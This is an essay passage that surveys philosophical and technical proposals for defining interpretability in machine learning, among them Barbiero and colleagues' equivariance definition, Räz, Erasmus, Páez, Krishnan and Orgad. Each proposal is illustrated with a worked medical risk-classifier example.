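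Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, object that earlier definitions don't tell developers how to build an interpretable model. Their own definition compares two functions. One is the classifier, m. The other, h, represents how a particular user would reason about the same case. The classifier and the user may describe the case differently, so the comparison also needs a translation, τ (unrelated to the tolerance factor for perovskites). The classifier is interpretable to that user if, for every input x:

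τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

On the left, the classifier's output is translated into the user's terms. On the right, the input is translated first, and the user works out the answer from the translated input. The two results must match.

We can try this on the rotated risk classifier, whose features u and v are mixtures of age and blood pressure. Let τ convert the features back to familiar units, and let it turn a score above 0 into "high risk":

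age = 50 + 7.07 × (u + v) and pressure = 130 + 14.1 × (u − v)

Take the patient with u = 1.41 and v = 0, and a doctor who knows the original formula.

| Route | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, then translation | −0.5 + 0.99 × 1.41 + 0.141 × 0 = 0.9 | "High risk" |
| Translation, then doctor | 60 years, 150 mmHg | −8.4 + 4.8 + 4.5 = 0.9, so "high risk" |

The routes agree for every other patient too, because the two formulas are the same function. By this definition, the rotated classifier is fully interpretable to the doctor, just like the original. The difficulty of using it now lies in applying τ. If software does the conversion, she sees ordinary numbers, but if she does it herself, she faces the same awkward arithmetic as before. The equation holds either way. Barbiero and colleagues present it as a formal version of Kim's informal definition, which required users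 to predict results "correctly and efficiently", but nothing in the equation corresponds to "efficiently".

With no limits on τ, the translation can include the network's output. Suppose it turns each input of a huge neural network into the sentence "the network calls this patient high risk" or "the network calls this patient low risk". A user can then predict the output correctly every time by repeating the last words. An explanation that gives away the answer in a simulation test has the same problem. The definition therefore needs some rule about which translations are acceptable.

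### Whose reasoning, and for how many patients?

Barbiero and colleagues conclude from the equation that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation, so it makes no sense to call a classifier interpretable without saying to whom. They also conclude that interpretability is a matter of degree, because the two routes may agree for only some inputs.

For example, a doctor who doesn't know the risk formula might expect it to behave like the small decision tree, which predicts high risk for anyone aged at least 55 with a pressure of at least 140 mmHg. If age and pressure are independent and follow bell curves with the averages and standard deviations used earlier, her predictions will match the classifier's for about 79% of patients. But answering "low risk" every time would match it for 69%, so, as in a simulation test, the gain over that baseline matters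 more than the agreement itself.

Another consequence is that a complete check can take impossibly long. There are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Barbiero and colleagues write that there are more of these images than atoms in the observable universe. That is wrong, since the usual estimate is around 10^80 atoms, but the mistake doesn't affect their point.

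Post hoc explanations add a second check. If a simple model imitates a neural network, its predictions have to match the network's, and the user's predictions have to match the simple model's. With two classes, if each pair agrees on 90% of cases, the user might match the network in only 80%.

### How concepts are supposed to make checking feasible

The proposed remedy is to describe each input by a few concepts that contain all the information in the pixels that is relevant to the class. Ten yes-or-no concepts give only 1,024 combinations to check. The number falls further if the model works in stages. If five concepts determine one intermediate concept, the other five determine another, and those two determine the class, a person has to check only 32 + 32 + 4 = 68 combinations.

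Concepts also provide the missing rule for translations. In this account, a concept pairs a description with the things it fits, such as the word "red" with all red things. A translation is sound if the new word fits the same things, so "red" may become the Latin "rubrum" but not "unum", which means "one".

Barbiero and colleagues prove that a full check can be shorter than the complete table of inputs only if suitable concepts and a sound translation exist. But the proof assumes that people check by going through a table, and they can check in other ways. Anyone can compare two linear formulas with 100 features by comparing 101 numbers, and simple algebra shows, without testing any patients, that the rotated and original risk formulas agree. An incomplete check can also be informative. If a user correctly predicts a classifier's output on all 300 randomly chosen cases, we can be about 95%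 confident that she would be wrong on fewer than 1% of cases from the same source.

The remedy assumes that the concepts capture everything relevant, but lists of concepts are usually incomplete. It also makes only the step from concepts to class easy to check, but nobody can check for every possible x-ray whether a network reports "bone spur" correctly.

Labels can be wrong even when every prediction matches. In one of the paper's examples, a model has two concepts named with the Latin words for zero and one, but the names are swapped. A translation that swaps them back makes the model's answers about even numbers agree with a person's. This satisfies the equation, but anyone who read the Latin labels literally would misunderstand the model. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that choosing the right translation requires more information, such as examples that people have labelled.

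### Four conditions instead of one

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) concede in a follow-up, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, that predicting a model's output is "essential (but not enough)". They keep the equation as the first of four conditions. The 2025 paper introduced concepts to make checking less work, but the new definition requires concepts.

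| Condition | What it requires | Does the rotated risk classifier meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | The user can predict the output | Only if someone converts u and v |
| Information invariance | The model keeps only what the task needs | Yes, since both features matter |
| Concept-closure invariance | The model's variables mean the same to the user | No |
| Structural invariance | The user can reason about models of this form | Yes, if she can reason about weighted sums |

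The third condition explains why the rotated form is worse than the standardised one. A standardised age of 1 means the patient is 60, so a doctor can translate it without knowing anything else about the patient. A value of u = 1.41 fits patients of many ages, so the doctor also needs v to work out the age and pressure. But the condition doesn't require units, since a standardised age and "striped" both meet it. The formal definition therefore supports the demand for features that people understand, but not the stricter demand for physical quantities.

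The fourth condition concerns how people think. The paper's example is a model that tends to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is present. A student who can only think in weighted sums can't represent this, because if each input alone raises the score, both together must raise it more. A researcher who can also imagine adding a correction for when both are present can predict the model's answers correctly, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

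Barbiero and colleagues' conditions disqualify much existing work. Feature attributions fail because they use the original inputs, which may be thousands of pixels. Models that combine readable concepts in an unrestricted neural network fail because the combination has no form a user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues also exclude such networks from medical risk scoring, where they consider it critical that a risk factor never lowers the score. This requirement, like other attempts to put domain knowledge into the definition, would also rule out the hospital classifier with the asthma rule, even though researchers could read it.

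The follow-up also answers Kevin Murphy, known for his machine-learning textbook, who wrote that "there is no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be". Barbiero and colleagues reply that three of their four conditions mention the user, so a single definition can allow for differences between people. However, they assume we already know which kinds of model a user can reason about. For a real doctor, someone would have to find that out by experiment. They also accept that future research may add conditions, so they don't regard the definition as final.

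Haufe and colleagues also want formal definitions, but a separate one for each purpose.

### Is there one concept to define?

In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) looks for a single concept of interpretability among models that nearly everyone considers interpretable, because it should be easiest to find there. He asks only how well people understand the function a trained model computes, and sets aside whether the model is right about the world.

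Even so, he finds that people understand linear formulas and decision trees in different ways. In the linear risk formula, ten more years of age add 0.8 to anyone's score, so a person who knows how the formula responds to a change for one patient knows how it responds for all of them. In the small tree, blood pressure makes no difference for a patient of 40 but can decide the result for a patient of 60, so a person has to see how the tree divides all the patients. The two kinds of model don't share an obvious mathematical property either. The only functions that belong to both families are those that give everyone the same output.

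Räz identifies four things that make a model harder to understand: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated effects of single features, and more complicated interactions between features. Reducing one can mean accepting more of another. For example, an additive model lets each feature have almost any smooth curve but allows no interactions, while the MARS method allows interactions but builds everything from straight segments. Räz sees no principled way to say which is more interpretable overall, and doubts that anyone could set a threshold above which a model counts as interpretable.

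He considers this variety harmless and compares it to mathematical proof. Different theorems need different methods, but mathematicians can still check each proof. In the same way, we don't need a general measure to say clearly what a person understands about a given model.

The comparison also supports an objection to Räz. All valid proofs share a property, since their conclusions follow from their premises. Barbiero and colleagues could answer that linear formulas and trees share one too, since people can predict the output of both, and that Räz has only described two ways of making a model predictable. For one doctor and one group of patients, we could even rank the two models by how often the doctor predicts their outputs correctly. But the ranking might reverse for another doctor, so Räz still seems right that models have no single degree of interpretability independent of their users.

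### Turning one explanation into another

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, define interpretability through explanation. They argue that we can already explain the output of even the largest neural network. They follow the philosopher Carl Hempel, who held that we explain an event by deducing it from laws and particular facts. A person could list the input, every weight, and the rule that the network picks the most probable class, and then deduce the output. A longer list is harder to understand, but the output still follows from it, so it is still an explanation.

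Interpretation then means turning an explanation into a more understandable one. In their example, an explanation of how a network classifies breast tissue mentions a variable v. Someone finds out that v stands for "radiologically white tissue" and rewrites the explanation with those words. Converting the rotated risk classifier back to years and mmHg is interpretation in this sense and loses nothing, whereas LIME loses something because it only approximates the classifier. An explanation can also be made simpler, without becoming inaccurate, by covering fewer cases. For example, if a network computes the absolute value of a number, we can say that it returns its input when the number is positive.

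Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find the distinction between explaining and interpreting artificial. Researchers who try to make a network interpretable want to understand it, and they don't usually have an explanation that they want to improve. Erasmus and colleagues could reply that the file containing the weights already provides one, even if nobody would normally call it an explanation. Beisbart and Räz prefer to treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms and define both in terms of understanding, which philosophers have studied in detail.

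Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, objects that it is either trivial or false to say that every network has an explanation. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever in the computer produced the output. If it means a true description that someone can give, Páez thinks it is false for deep networks. One of his reasons is that many different sets of weights can produce equivalent models, so we can't verify which set produced a given output. This isn't convincing, since a developer can read the weights that the computer used. His better argument is that Hempel required laws to be general, whereas a list of weights describes one artefact made for one purpose. Erasmus and colleagues might answer that the weights determine an output for every possible input, which is general in a way, but this is far from what scientists usually mean by a law.

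Whoever is right about Hempel, the definition depends on the phrase "more understandable". Erasmus and colleagues say that what counts as more understandable varies from person to person, so they would still need something like a simulation test to tell whether an interpretation has succeeded.

### Understanding as the ability to use a system

Páez doubts that anyone will find necessary and sufficient conditions for "explanation" in machine learning, and would stop looking for a definition. He proposes asking instead whether people understand a system, judged by how successfully they use it. A student who can say that carbon dioxide causes global warming may only have memorised the answer. She understands it if she can use a climate model to work out what would happen under other conditions. Similarly, a doctor shows some understanding of the risk classifier if she can predict that a patient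 would be low risk with a blood pressure below 120 mmHg, or can find and correct a fault.

On this view, there are many kinds of success and no single benchmark. Standards also change over time. In the seventeenth century, scholars considered a theory of motion intelligible only if objects acted on each other by contact, but after Newton's success they accepted gravity acting at a distance. Páez also allows an explanation to be partly false if it is true enough for its purpose, whereas Rudin objects to post hoc explanations because they must be wrong somewhere.

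One difficulty is that people can use a system successfully without understanding it. In the experiment with photographs of meals, they could have matched the classifier's accuracy by accepting every recommendation. Páez can answer that only some kinds of success count, such as predicting the effect of a change or repairing the system, because copying the output doesn't help with those. But predicting the effect of a change means getting the same answer as the classifier for the altered input, which is very close to what Barbiero's equation requires. Páez would then have a similar test, without claiming that it is the only one.

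### Why not aim at the goals directly?

The philosopher Krishnan took the most sceptical position in "Against Interpretability" (2020). Beisbart and Räz report her as arguing that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as justifying a model's use, preventing discrimination, or combining a model with human judgement. Since we can describe each of these goals without mentioning interpretability, she concludes, we should pursue them directly. According to Erasmus and colleagues, she also fears that searching for definitions will lead people to see more transparency as the only solution to problems that can be solved in other ways.

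Her argument works well when we can test directly whether a goal has been met. Journalists could compare COMPAS's error rates for Black and white defendants without understanding its formula. The argument also seems to apply to some scientific uses. Beisbart and Räz discuss the philosopher Emily Sullivan's case study of a network that identifies melanoma. Sullivan argues that such a network can improve scientists' understanding of the disease even if they know little about how the network works, provided they have good evidence of how it relates to real melanomas.

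Beisbart and Räz reply that interpretability may be valuable in itself or, if not, useful for almost any purpose, as money is. The first reply is weak by their own account, because people usually seek to understand things they find worth studying, and a bank's loan classifier may not be one of them. The second is better, but interpretability doesn't help with every task. The people who saw the apartment-price formula could predict the model's output better, but they corrected less for its worst mistake.

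A more persuasive reply is that we can't always state the goal in advance. Nobody at the hospital would have written a test for whether the classifier treated asthma as protective, because nobody expected it to. Researchers noticed the rule because they could read the model. Krishnan could still say, correctly, that the goal was safety, but nobody would have known from that what to test for.

### Judging explanations by the decisions they change

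In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (May 2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by what it enables people to do. They call research actionable if its insights about a model lead people to decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, for purposes outside interpretability research. Barbiero and colleagues use "actionable" differently, to describe a definition that helps developers design models.

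Orgad and colleagues rate research on how concrete its proposed action is and how well anyone has tested it. A rule against using a classifier's score to decide which asthma patients to send home is more concrete than a warning that the classifier may be unsafe for them, and a hospital could test the rule against past cases. The group also wants researchers to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives. If an explanation helps developers correct a language model, it should do so better than rewriting the model's instructions or retraining it. Researchers now often compare interpretability methods only with one another, so the best of them may still be worse than a simple alternative.

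The proposal responds to a problem that was evident at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who described the work as insufficiently actionable. The computer scientist David Bau has defended curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody can predict which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that such research is necessary, but they want the field to track usefulness without asking every project to demonstrate it immediately.

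But usefulness can't replace a definition entirely. A hospital that buys a more accurate blood pressure monitor will make better decisions without understanding its classifier any better. To exclude such cases, Orgad and colleagues limit the subject to work that aims to explain or analyse a model. A false explanation can also be useful. Suppose a bank tells its staff that a loan classifier uses only income and debt, when it also uses the applicant's postcode. The staff might check the income and debt figures more carefully and make better decisions. Orgad and colleagues guard against this by including faithfulness among their criteria, with understandability as a separate requirement, so their proposal relies on some idea of what an explanation has to be.

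The idea of interpretability can be fairly loose. Medical researchers test drugs without agreeing on a definition of health, though they do have to define the outcome of each trial. Similarly, researchers can test whether an explanation helps doctors find faults without first defining "interpretable".

A precise definition doesn't tell us how much interpretability is enough. The doctor who thinks of the risk formula as a small tree predicts its classification correctly for 79% of patients, which might be acceptable if she only wants a rough idea of how it behaves. But whenever she is wrong, she expects low risk and the formula gives high. She would fail to predict more than two-thirds of its high-risk classifications, so a hospital that wanted her to check those would have to explain the formula better.
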